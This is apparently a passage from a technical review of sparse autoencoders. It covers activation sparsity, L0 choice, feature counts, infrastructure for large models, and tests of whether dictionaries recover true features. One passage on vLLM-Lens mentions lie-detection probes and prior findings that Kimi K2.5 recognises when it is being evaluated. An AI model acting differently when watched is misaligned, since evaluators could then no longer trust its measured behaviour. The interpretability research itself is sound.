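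Most current language models use smoother activation functions, which produce many values near zero but almost none exactly zero. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how many neurons can be set to zero with little loss of accuracy. For each token, they kept just enough of the largest activations to make up a chosen fraction of the total absolute activation, and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered this fraction and recorded the highest share of zeros at which the model kept at least 99% of its original accuracy, averaged over nine tests of knowledge and reasoning.

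| Model | Neurons per MLP | Zeros tolerated, base model | Zeros tolerated, instruction-tuned | Neurons kept, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50% | 50% | 3,441 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 59% | 63% | 4,243 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 69% | 79% | 4,691 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74% | 84% | 5,565 |

The last column is calculated from the second and third. The largest model's MLPs have about three times as many neurons as the smallest model's, but the model needs only about 1.6 times as many on each token. Szatkowski and colleagues expect even larger models to be sparser, though they measured models only up to roughly 30 billion parameters. The tolerated share also varied considerably between tests.

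Even the 27-billion-parameter model keeps thousands of neurons per token, whereas an SAE typically has tens or hundreds of active latents. Tolerance to zeros isn't evidence that single neurons represent sparse properties, because the base version of Gemma 3 27B also tolerated 51% zeros in the vector that enters each MLP. That vector comes from the residual stream, whose axes have no special meaning, so many of its entries could be dropped just because they were small.

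### How the trainer's choice of L0 affects the dictionary

The person who trains a dictionary partly determines its average density by setting L0 through k or the strength of the sparsity penalty. For example, a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents and k = 20 has an average density of 0.03% on any text. Only the distribution of densities around that average can reflect the language model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether the choice of L0 also affects the directions an SAE learns. They used five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. They then initialized an SAE with the correct directions and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active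 latents over a batch. The latents for the other four features all picked up some of the first feature's direction. When the first feature instead tended to be absent if the others were present, those latents picked up a negative amount of its direction. By the same process, a latent for French poetry could contain a negative amount of the direction for Harry Potter.

A smaller example shows why training favours such mixtures. Two perpendicular features have the value 1 when active, and only one latent may fire per token. The first feature occurs alone on 40% of tokens, both occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. With the correct directions, the SAE reconstructs the first feature exactly when it is alone but loses one feature when both are active, for an average squared error of 0.4. If the first latent's direction is instead a mixture of 0.6 parts of the first feature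 and 0.4 parts of the second, scaled to length 1, the error is 0.308 when the first feature is alone and 0.077 when both are active, so the average drops to 0.154. The correct dictionary provably isn't even a local minimum of the error if some tokens have more active features than the SAE may use, at least in an idealized SAE with perpendicular features and no offsets.

In a larger test with 50 features, about 11 were active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features together but many stayed correct, while with an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. The incorrect SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and at low L0 the wrong dictionary would look better on such a plot. During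 training, when the researchers lowered L0 from 20 to 11, the SAE still learned the right features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, so the researchers propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine between decoder columns. Latents that mix in the same feature point in more similar directions, which raises this average. In the toy models, the average was lowest at the true L0. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this method gave an L0 of about 200 to 250. Simple classifiers limited to 16 latents also performed best in roughly that range on a collection of more than 100 classification tasks. Of the public SAEs for which the researchers found a listed L0, most had an L0 below 100.

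The evidence that L0 can be too low is stronger than the evidence for any particular value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the curve of average cosines is sometimes nearly flat over a wide range, and they recommend using it together with other tests. A single L0 may also not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma seemed to become cleaner while others became worse. The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. It fell from 11 to about 7.6 when the dictionary had 25 latents for the 50 toy features.

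Two dictionaries for the same layer can have different density histograms even though the model is the same. Raising L0 from 50 to 200 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents raises the average density from 0.15% to 0.61%. If all latents fired four times as often, the whole histogram would move 0.6 units to the right on a log10 axis. The cosine histogram would also change, since the latents would mix fewer or different features.

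### Counting the features in use

Activity can also provide an estimate of how many features a layer represents. Counting every latent that fires at least once gives equal weight to a latent that fires constantly and one that fires once, and it depends on the sample size. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead weight latents by their share of the total activation. If Zᵢ is the sum of latent i's values over all tokens, its share is

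pᵢ = Zᵢ / Σ Zⱼ, summed over all n latents

and the number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F equals n when n latents have equal shares of the activation, and is close to 1 when one latent has nearly all of it. The measure of superposition is F divided by the layer's width m, and a value above 1 counts as superposition.

Suppose four latents have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1.75 × ln 2, so F = 2^1.75, or about 3.36. In a two-dimensional layer, that is 1.68 effective features per dimension. Other formulas weight the rare latents differently. Counting every latent equally gives 4, and 1/Σ pᵢ², another common measure, gives 2.91.

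Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. This seems only loosely right, because the four perpendicular directions in the example need four dimensions even if some are rarely active. A layer could also have more features than dimensions and still score below 1 if a few features dominated. F is better understood as a measure of how widely activity is spread over the dictionary. Very rare latents hardly affect it, so the sampling problem is much less serious than for the density histogram.

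Researchers tested the measure on 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five dimensions, with sparsity ranging from almost none to almost complete. They trained an SAE with 40 latents on each model's activations and compared the result with reference values from the model's weights. The correlation was 0.94, which shows that the measure ranks toy models correctly by their degree of superposition, but not that its absolute values are right.

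The researchers stress that their results on trained networks are exploratory and come from small models. In Pythia-70M, a language model with a width of 512, the count was highest in an early MLP, where about 21,000 of 32,768 latents fired. The count fell in the middle layers, rose again and fell before the output. The paper gives two values of F for the early MLP, 5,600 in the text and about 10,000 beside the plot, which correspond to 11 and 20 effective features per dimension.

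Transformers that reverse a short sequence of numbers gave a different result. These had about 12 effective features. As the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the ratio rose to about 1 and leveled off, and performance collapsed. This fits the theory that superposition works only for sparse features, because the features of such a task are active on most inputs.

### What the count assumes about the dictionary

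F is computed from the latents, so it counts features only if each latent matches one feature. If the SAE in the example splits its most active feature into two latents with shares of 1/4 each, F rises 41%, from 3.36 to 4.76, even though the layer hasn't changed. The count falls when the SAE merges features or misses them entirely.

Training settings affect how much splitting occurs. In a network with 64 neurons trained on a simple logical task, Bereska and colleagues varied the dictionary size from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a moderate L1 penalty, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a weak penalty it kept rising. They conclude that counts are comparable only between networks analysed with identical settings. Identical settings may not be enough if the networks have different numbers of active features, because the same L0 could be right for one network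 and too low for the other.

The formula also assumes that a latent's total activation reflects its importance. This requires decoder columns of equal length, because doubling a latent's values and halving its decoder column increases the latent's share of total activation without changing the reconstruction. The formula counts latents that always fire together as separate features, and it counts a circular feature, such as the months of the year, once for every latent that covers part of the circle.

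### Robustness and superposition

Researchers can use such a count to test whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that it does, because an attacker could slightly change many features whose directions overlap with that of one target feature, and the interference would add up. If so, adversarial training, in which a network trains on such attacks, should reduce superposition.

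Bereska and colleagues measured F in image classifiers before and after adversarial training. It rose to as much as twice its original value in networks trained to distinguish two classes, but fell by up to 60% in those trained on ten. Narrow networks tended to lose features and wide ones to gain them. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, early layers lost up to half of their effective features while late layers gained up to four times as many. The researchers suggest that networks with spare capacity add features that help resist adversarial attacks, while those without it have to drop some. They trained a new SAE for each network, so part of the change could come from differences in how well the SAEs fit.

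*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) avoids this problem by using toy autoencoders with known features. Each model compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions. In the main experiment, 30 strong features have their values multiplied by 6, and 70 weak features have theirs multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At the two highest levels, 88% and 90%, models with ordinary training dropped none. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing the features that are easiest to attack, which leaves fewer features to share the dimensions.

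The design makes this outcome likely. The attacks are 10% as large as the average length of the input vector, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. At 90% sparsity, an attack has a size of about 0.9, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack can easily overwhelm it. The four sparsity levels also come from a range that Elimadi chose because adversarially trained models consistently drop more features there.

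The two studies are compatible, since a model with 100 features and 20 dimensions has little spare capacity, and Bereska and colleagues also found reductions when spare capacity was low. Neither study applied adversarial training to a language model. Elimadi proposes using SAEs to repeat the test on real networks, but it would again be hard to separate a change in the network from a change in the SAE's dictionary.

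## Running the analysis on models with billions of parameters

A density histogram that covers the rarest latents can require running hundreds of millions of tokens through the language model. One graphics processor (GPU) is enough for a small model. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, every stage requires substantial computing resources: running the model, recording its activations, training a dictionary on them, and computing and serving the displays.

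*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an analysis of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire recorded the activations of one layer for 3 billion tokens and trained an SAE on them. The company reported these figures itself, but their consistency can be checked with arithmetic.

### Three billion tokens through Kimi K2 Thinking

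The model has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, according to its documentation, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*. In 60 of the layers, the MLP is a mixture of experts, in which a router picks 8 of 384 small networks, the experts, for each token. One further expert processes every token. Each token therefore uses only about 32 billion of the trillion parameters.

One layer's activations for 3 billion tokens contain 21.5 trillion numbers, which take up 43 TB at 16 bits each. Goodfire reports about 33 TB after compression, or 11,000 bytes per token. Compression would therefore have saved about a quarter of the space, which is plausible. At the same rate, recording all 61 layers would take about 2,000 TB.

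The speed figures also agree. Goodfire reports 14,000 tokens per second on a node (one machine with eight GPUs). Ten nodes would process 140,000 tokens per second and finish 3 billion tokens in just under six hours, using about 480 GPU-hours. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, or 64 billion operations per token here. Each GPU would need to perform about 112 trillion operations per second, which is well within what current data-centre GPUs can do.

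Goodfire's comparisons with slower methods are less precise. It says the job would take over a year at 100 tokens per second, but the exact figure is 347 days. It also estimates that a more naive approach would take closer to a week on the same ten nodes, which implies about 500 tokens per second on each node. The post doesn't describe that approach, so it's unclear how much of the 28-fold difference comes from Goodfire's own changes and how much from the existing software it built on.

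The post also doesn't report the number of latents in the dictionary or its reconstruction error, though it does show examples of latents and of steering the model's written reasoning. It is much better evidence that one can record activations at this scale than that the resulting dictionary is good.

### Recording from an inference server

Goodfire built on SGLang, an open-source inference server (software that runs large models for many users at once). Such servers are fast because they rearrange the work to keep the GPUs busy, but this rearranging makes it hard to match each activation to its token.

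The first complication is batching, because the server joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long list. If it combines texts of 5, 3 and 8 tokens, it produces a table with 16 activation vectors, and the seventh belongs to the second token of the second text. Goodfire's software saves the boundaries between texts along with the activations, and later uses them to split the table by text.

The server also splits long prompts. If it processes a text of 10,000 tokens in pieces of 4,096, the hundredth vector in the third piece belongs to token 8,292 of the text. The software has to add up the lengths of the earlier pieces to find each vector's position, and label each piece so that a later program can join them.

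If the wrong tokens were attached to the activation vectors, the feature pages would highlight the wrong words, but the mistake would be easy to miss during training. An SAE treats each vector separately, and training usually shuffles them anyway, so the mismatch wouldn't change the reconstruction error.

Kimi K2 Thinking is too large for one GPU, so Goodfire shards each layer's weights across eight. During a layer's computation, a GPU may hold only part of a result until the GPUs add their parts together. Goodfire records the residual stream just after the MLP's output is added to it. The GPUs have already combined their results by then, so the software needs no extra step to assemble a complete vector.

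Servers can also record the GPU's instructions for a pass through the model and replay them, which is faster than issuing each one again. These recordings, called CUDA graphs, make it difficult to insert a step that saves activations only under certain conditions, so Goodfire chose not to support them. CUDA graphs mainly help when a model writes text one token at a time, whereas for SAE training Goodfire could prepare all the texts in advance, including the model's own responses, and then process many tokens of each text at once.

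Moving the data can slow the model down too. At 14,000 tokens per second, one layer produces about 200 MB of 16-bit activations per second on each node, which isn't much for modern storage. But if the GPU has to wait for every copy to finish, throughput drops sharply. Goodfire's software copies the activations to a reserved area of GPU memory so the model can continue. One background process moves them to ordinary memory, and another sorts, compresses and saves them. Recording all 61 layers would produce about 12 GB per second per node, and storage could then become the bottleneck.

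### Storing activations or computing them again

A researcher can avoid storing the 33 TB of activations by training the SAE while the language model runs and discarding each activation after use, but must then run the model again for every new dictionary.

For *Gemma Scope*, Google's 2024 set of dictionaries, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) stored activations instead of regenerating them. Storing 32-bit activations for 8 billion tokens took about 100 tebibytes (110 TB) per location in Gemma 2 9B, which is consistent with the model's width of 3,584. The whole project took about 20 pebibytes (22,500 TB). By their estimate, keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than generating them once more. They expect this tradeoff to change if disk space is limited, disks are slow, or researchers know all the training settings in advance.

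Stored activations also have to be read from disk quickly, because an SAE is a small network that processes data fast and each token is now a vector of thousands of numbers. In one of Google's examples, eight TPUv3 chips processed 4,096 vectors in 45 milliseconds while training an SAE with 131,072 latents. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day, and training at the width of Gemma 2 9B requires reading 1.3 GB per second. Lieberum and colleagues let several training jobs share a server that reads each batch once, which is useful when the jobs differ only in their sparsity settings.

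Another way to save space is to use the same activations more than once. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) adapts a rule for repeated text in language-model training, which converts repeated tokens into a smaller number of "effective" new ones. It estimates where the benefit of more varied activations levels off for each dictionary size and training budget, and how much storage reusing activations saves. For example, if Goodfire had used a billion tokens three times, it would have needed 11 TB instead of 33. However, a smaller sample may contain too few examples of rare features.

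The choice of which activations to keep also affects later comparisons. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the Gemma and Llama dictionaries it tested exclude the markers at the start and end of a text. The makers of Qwen Scope instead removed activations with very large norms but didn't specify the cutoff, so the paper had to try cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm to evaluate their dictionaries.

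### Training a million latents

A dictionary with one million latents for Kimi K2 Thinking would have 7,168 encoder weights and 7,168 decoder weights for each latent, or 14.3 billion parameters in total. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps four numbers for each parameter: its value, its current gradient, and running averages of the gradient and of the squared gradient. At 32 bits each, these take 16 bytes per parameter, so training needs

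14.3 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 229 GB

A batch of 4,096 tokens adds 16 GB if the software stores every latent's value, including the zeros. The total is then about 246 GB, slightly more than three 80 GB GPUs can hold. Lieberum and colleagues configured Adam so that the average of past gradients has no effect. Software can therefore leave out that average, one of the four numbers, which reduces the 229 GB to 172 GB.

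The best way to divide the work depends on the dictionary's size. Lieberum and colleagues gave every chip a full copy of their smallest dictionaries and a different share of the data. For larger dictionaries, they divided the latents among the chips. Each chip then computes part of the reconstruction, and the chips add these parts together. In the Kimi example, the reconstructions they add contain 29 million numbers per batch, whereas chips with full copies would have to exchange gradients for all 14.3 billion parameters.

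Training such a dictionary may take more computation than running the model it describes. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which comes to 86 billion here. A pass through Kimi K2 Thinking takes 64 billion per token. The dictionary has far fewer parameters than the model, but training uses all of them on every token and also computes gradients. Software can reduce the computation by skipping the decoder columns of inactive latents.

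Dictionaries that span several layers are harder still. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent in one layer can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. With 61 layers, this gives 1,891 blocks of decoder weights instead of 61. McDougall and colleagues explain that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, as does the computation if done in the straightforward way. For Gemma Scope 2, they spread the weights over many devices and skipped inactive latents, which made the computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Even so, they trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

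They also saved time by starting from trained dictionaries. Their multi-layer dictionaries began with latents from single-layer dictionaries. Whenever they chose a latent, they skipped the latents in later layers whose encoder rows best matched its decoder column, because these were probably duplicates. They adapted the base models' dictionaries to the instruction-tuned models instead of training new ones.

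### Published costs

Shi and colleagues collected costs from several projects. The table adds storage figures for the two Gemma Scope releases. A100s and H100s are data-centre GPUs, and the RTX 3090 is a consumer GPU.

| Work | Setting | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | more than 400 SAEs, not counting versions with different sparsity | over 20% of GPT-3's training compute; 22,500 TB stored |
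| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | about 110,000 TB stored; over 1 trillion dictionary parameters |
| Training one dictionary | one location in Gemma 2 2B | 500 million tokens |
| Training one dictionary | chess or Othello model, 300 million tokens | under 24 hours on one A100 |
| Evaluating one dictionary | SAEBench, 16,000 latents | 110 minutes on one RTX 3090, plus 152 minutes of setup |
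| Evaluating one dictionary | chess or Othello model | under 5 minutes |
| Auditing SAEBench | repeated tests on real and synthetic data | 500–650 H100-hours of evaluation; 84 of training |

According to figures from Google DeepMind (2025), Gemma Scope 2 took about five times as much storage as the first release, and its dictionaries together have roughly as many parameters as Kimi K2 Thinking. These figures don't determine how much compute the project used, which also depends on the number of training tokens for each dictionary.

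Evaluation can take a large share of the compute. SAEBench compares more than 200 dictionaries, and evaluating 200 at 110 minutes each would take one RTX 3090 about 15 days. The audit used six to eight times as much compute for evaluation as for training, because measuring the noise in a score requires many repeated tests.

The number of training tokens also varies widely. Google used 4 billion for its smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries and 16 billion for those with a million latents. Goodfire used 3 billion for a much larger model, in what it calls an initial pass.

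### How error falls with dictionary size

More latents reduce the reconstruction error, but with diminishing returns. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) gives the formula that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fitted to dictionaries for a model in the GPT-4 series:

L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

Here L is the error, n is the number of latents in the dictionary, and k is the number active per token. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and it shrinks faster when k is larger. B(k) is the error that would remain with an arbitrarily large dictionary and the same k.

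Shi and colleagues report a fit of this kind for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The share of variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained is

0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

| Latents | Unexplained variance from the fit |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% |
| 65,536 | 27% |
| 131,072 | 25% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% |
| 16 million | 20% |

Halving the part of the error above the floor takes about nine times as many latents. The last row is an extrapolation, and its dictionary would have about 115 billion parameters, roughly 12 times as many as the language model. Released dictionaries improve at a similar rate. In measurements from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, using four times as many latents, with nearly the same number active, lowered the error by about 15% for one layer of Gemma 3 1B and 17% for one layer of GPT-2. The formula for Gemma 2 9B gives a 14% reduction when the number of latents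 rises from 16,384 to 65,536.

The floor of 18.6% also comes from extrapolating the curve, so it isn't a proven limit. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations contain an unstructured part that no list of directions captures well. They trained SAEs on random Gaussian data of the same dimension as GPT-2 small's activations and found that error fell with dictionary size with an exponent of about 0.04, compared with 0.26 for the real activations. Doubling the dictionary would cut the error by 3% on the random data and 16% on the real data. An unstructured part is therefore a reasonable explanation for the floor, but the cause is unsettled. Shi and colleagues point out that the minimum overlap between feature directions can't explain it, because that limit applies to a different reconstruction problem.

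A larger dictionary also needs enough training data. For a fixed model width, training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, republished as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), tested many ways of dividing a compute budget between latents and steps. With the best division, the training loss fell roughly as a power of total compute, and the best numbers of latents and steps also grew as powers of compute. Increasing the dictionary size should therefore help less when the data stays fixed at 3 billion tokens than when the data grows too.

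### Computing and serving the displays

Once the dictionary exists, the plots take little computation. The table lists the estimated number of operations for one million latents in Kimi K2 Thinking, assuming 3 billion tokens for training and 100 million for the feature pages.

| Stage | Operations |
|---|---|
| Run the model on the training text | 1.9 × 10²⁰ |
| Train the dictionary | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
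| Run the model on the text for the feature pages | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Compute latent values on that text | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Compute every pairwise cosine | 7 × 10¹⁵ |

At Goodfire's speed, one node would need about two hours to run the model on 100 million tokens. Storing the latent values is a bigger concern. A full table with a value for each of one million latents on every token would have 100 trillion entries and take up 400 TB. If 100 latents are active per token, only 10 billion entries are above zero. Storing only those entries, each as a value and the latent's number, would take about 80 GB.

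Public sites often use much smaller samples. Neuronpedia used 3.1 million tokens to find examples for the 32,768 latents of an SAE in Llama 3.1 8B. It used only 2.1 million tokens (16,384 prompts of 128 tokens) for the 163,840 latents of a transcoder in Qwen3 4B.

A million pages would take up only about 100 GB at Neuronpedia's average of about 100 kilobytes per item, and automatic labels would cost a few hundred dollars at the prices reported earlier. But processing can still take weeks when a release has many dictionaries. Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. In late January, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the weights were final but that they were still uploading displays and labels for some models. They expected to finish by mid-February.

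Interactive functions, such as testing a new sentence on a feature page or steering the model, require the language model to be running. A trillion parameters stored at four bits each take up 500 GB of GPU memory, even when nobody is using the site. The site can show precomputed examples without a GPU.

### Software for reading activations

TransformerLens uses the same names for internal quantities across many models and lets users read or change them. It suits detailed experiments on smaller models. nnsight also lets users read and edit activations with short pieces of Python code. For models too large for the user's own hardware, it can send that code to a shared remote service run by its developer, the US research project NDIF (National Deep Inference Fabric). By January 2026, Neuronpedia was using nnsight for Gemma 3, gpt-oss and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

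TransformerLens and the standard version of nnsight build on Hugging Face Transformers, the usual Python library for open models, which is much slower than an inference server such as vLLM. Newer tools, including *vLLM-Lens* from a UK government code repository, record activations in vLLM itself. The developers of vLLM-Lens generated 1,000 responses with the 30-billion-parameter model OPT-30B while recording one layer of the residual stream. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as the current vLLM version of nnsight, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without recording.

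The developers had optimized *vLLM-Lens* on the same computing cluster they used for the test, which may have favoured it. They also tested an unreleased version of nnsight, which was as fast as *vLLM-Lens* on one GPU but 1.9 times slower on four. They didn't test nnsight's remote service.

*vLLM-Lens* can also spread a model over several machines. Its developers used it to run three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, which also has a trillion parameters. This took 4 minutes and 26 seconds on 16 H100s, compared with about two minutes on two H100s for Gemma 3 27B. One practical reason they give for studying models this large is that earlier work had found that Kimi K2.5 could recognize when it was being evaluated, but hadn't found this in smaller models.

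The tool reads only the residual stream, which is enough for an SAE trained there but not for a transcoder. Neuronpedia's interp-engine, released in August 2026, offers 34 recording points with the same names across models. Its creator reports over 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek V4 Flash (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*), which has 284 billion parameters (LMSYS, 2026). In a demonstration of the Jacobian lens on the same model, interp-engine was about seven times as fast. Throughput counts all the requests a server handles together, so the 40-fold figure probably reflects batching, and a user with a single prompt should expect a speedup closer to sevenfold.

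Both figures come from the developers, who also published the benchmark results. Lin reports that comparing interp-engine's outputs with those of other software on more than 50 models uncovered errors in some of the other programs. Such checks matter for every plot described so far, because a wrongly recorded activation can still look like a valid vector. Interp-engine also includes a calculator that suggests which GPUs a model needs.

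DeepSeek V4 is another reason to use standard names. It has several parallel residual streams that mix between layers, instead of just one. A layer therefore has no single vector h of width m, so anyone who publishes a dictionary or an overlap plot has to specify which streams it covers. interp-engine can read and change these streams.

### Mixture-of-experts layers and closed weights

Researchers can train an SAE on the residual stream of a mixture-of-experts model. Goodfire recorded the stream after the outputs of all the chosen experts were added to it, so each token had one ordinary vector. But the recording doesn't show what each expert contributed.

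Analyzing neurons inside the experts is harder. Each MLP in Kimi K2 Thinking has 384 experts with 2,048 neurons each, or about 786,000 neurons in addition to the shared expert. If the router uses the experts equally, each one processes about 2% of tokens, or 62 million of Goodfire's 3 billion. A server may also place the experts on different GPUs, so a program that records their neurons' activations has to follow each token to the right GPU.

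A transcoder for a mixture-of-experts layer has to imitate a function that changes with the router's choice, and there are about 10¹⁶ ways to choose 8 experts from 384. Researchers could train a separate transcoder for each expert, but rarely used experts would have little training data. They could also hold the router's choices fixed when building an attribution graph for one prompt, as they do with attention patterns. The graph would then show what the chosen experts did but not why the router chose them.

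Fast servers also have a more general limitation because they only run the model forwards. That is enough to record activations or apply a finished Jacobian lens. Fitting a new lens or computing an attribution graph requires derivatives through the model, and calculating them requires keeping many intermediate results in memory. A tool that can quickly read activations from a trillion-parameter model may therefore be unable to make some of the displays researchers use on smaller models.

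Companies that sell access to models with closed weights generally return text, and sometimes token probabilities, but not activations. Only the developer, or someone it gives internal access, can train a dictionary or test a latent by changing it. Shi and colleagues note that this limits independent replication of results on proprietary models. If a developer published only the dictionary, outsiders could plot the overlaps between its decoder columns, but they would still need activations from the model to build feature pages, measure densities or find out which latents fire together.

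## Whether the plots show the model or the dictionary

Maps, overlap histograms and density plots all describe a dictionary's latents. A researcher who reads them as descriptions of the model assumes that the model's activations are sparse sums of feature directions and that the dictionary has recovered those directions, with one latent for each feature. If both assumptions are true, a plot of the latents is also a plot of the model's features.

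Chess models show that the first assumption can hold fairly well while the second fails. Researchers can list properties that a chess model should represent, such as which piece is on which square. Shi and colleagues report that linear probes score 0.98 out of 1 at reading such properties from the activations, so the model represents them along directions. The best dictionaries score only 0.48 when a single SAE latent has to identify each property, and 0.85 on a test that allows several latents per property. Dictionaries trained on a chess model with random weights score 0.11 and 0.01 on the same two tests, so most of what the ordinary dictionaries recover comes from the trained model.

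Nobody has such a list for a language model, and the circles of days and months show that not every feature is a single direction. Training an SAE doesn't test the first assumption either, because an SAE returns sparse latents for any collection of vectors. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which SAEs found features even in transformers with random weights.

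### Tests with known directions

To test the second assumption, Korznikov and colleagues generated synthetic activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so the dictionary matched the true number of features and their sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder column had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with its direction.

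In one version of the data, all the features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about three in a million to 6%, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. The table's last column comes from SynthSAEBench, a separate synthetic test with correlated features, and gives the average cosine between each true direction and its best match.

| SAE type | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies | Average best cosine, SynthSAEBench |
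|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% | 0.31 |

With equal frequencies, the three types that failed still explained about 67% of the variance of the activations. With unequal frequencies, all four explained about 71%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the directions are right. An SAE that can choose a different 20 of its 3,200 directions for each token can approximate most activations without using the true features, even though any fixed 20 span at most a fifth of the dimensions in a 100-dimensional space.

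The large differences between architectures make it hard to draw a general conclusion about SAEs. TopK's success shows that, when the features were equally common, the data contained enough information to find every direction. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. They don't expect this advantage to carry over to language models, because TopK did no better than the other types in their tests on real activations.

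They also argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, since their features were independent. But their layer has unusually many active features for its size. With 20 active in 100 dimensions, the typical interference is about 0.45 for a feature with value 1, compared with 0.09 in the earlier example with 2,304 dimensions. Recovery also varies across synthetic tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports average cosines of 0.56 to 0.79 on SynthSAEBench, using different settings and a different matching rule. None of these figures gives the recovery rate for a language model.

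When SAEs recover so few of the true features, plots of their latents are misleading. In the equal-frequency test, nearly every cell in an overlap heatmap for the BatchTopK SAE would compare two directions that aren't features. With unequal frequencies, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features, so the left side of a density histogram, which shows the rarely active latents, would consist mostly of latents that match no true feature.

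A correct direction doesn't guarantee a correct density either. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment in which a dictionary matched the directions of 22 features with a cosine above 0.90, but for two of them the matching latent never fired when the feature was present. In a deliberately degraded dictionary, this happened for up to 17. A map or overlap plot would place these latents correctly, but their densities would be wrong.

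### Dictionaries with frozen directions

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual scores can distinguish a trained dictionary from a largely random one. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and three kinds of control. In the first, they set the decoder columns to random directions and froze them. In the second, they froze the encoder rows instead. In the third, the decoder columns could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

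The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three runs. The probing columns show how accurately a simple classifier identifies a concept, such as a person's profession, from one or five latents. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing column gives scores on RAVEL, which tests whether swapping latent values can change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

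| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions scored 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.87 for the controls, according to the paper's summary. Its main text gives 0.88 for the control with the constrained decoder. These scores come from single runs.

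Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their case when they conclude that their controls match trained SAEs. They quote the best control for each test, and no single control does well on all of them. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but is far behind on editing, while the constrained decoder does the reverse. Across the layers and models tested, the trained dictionary explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and was significantly better in 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

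The constrained decoder is also only partly random. A column that must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so up to 36% of its squared length can be learned. With the limit tightened to 0.95, which leaves about 10% to be learned, editing fell only to 0.68 and one-latent probing to 0.64. The learned part of the directions therefore matters, but most of the score on these tests doesn't depend on it.

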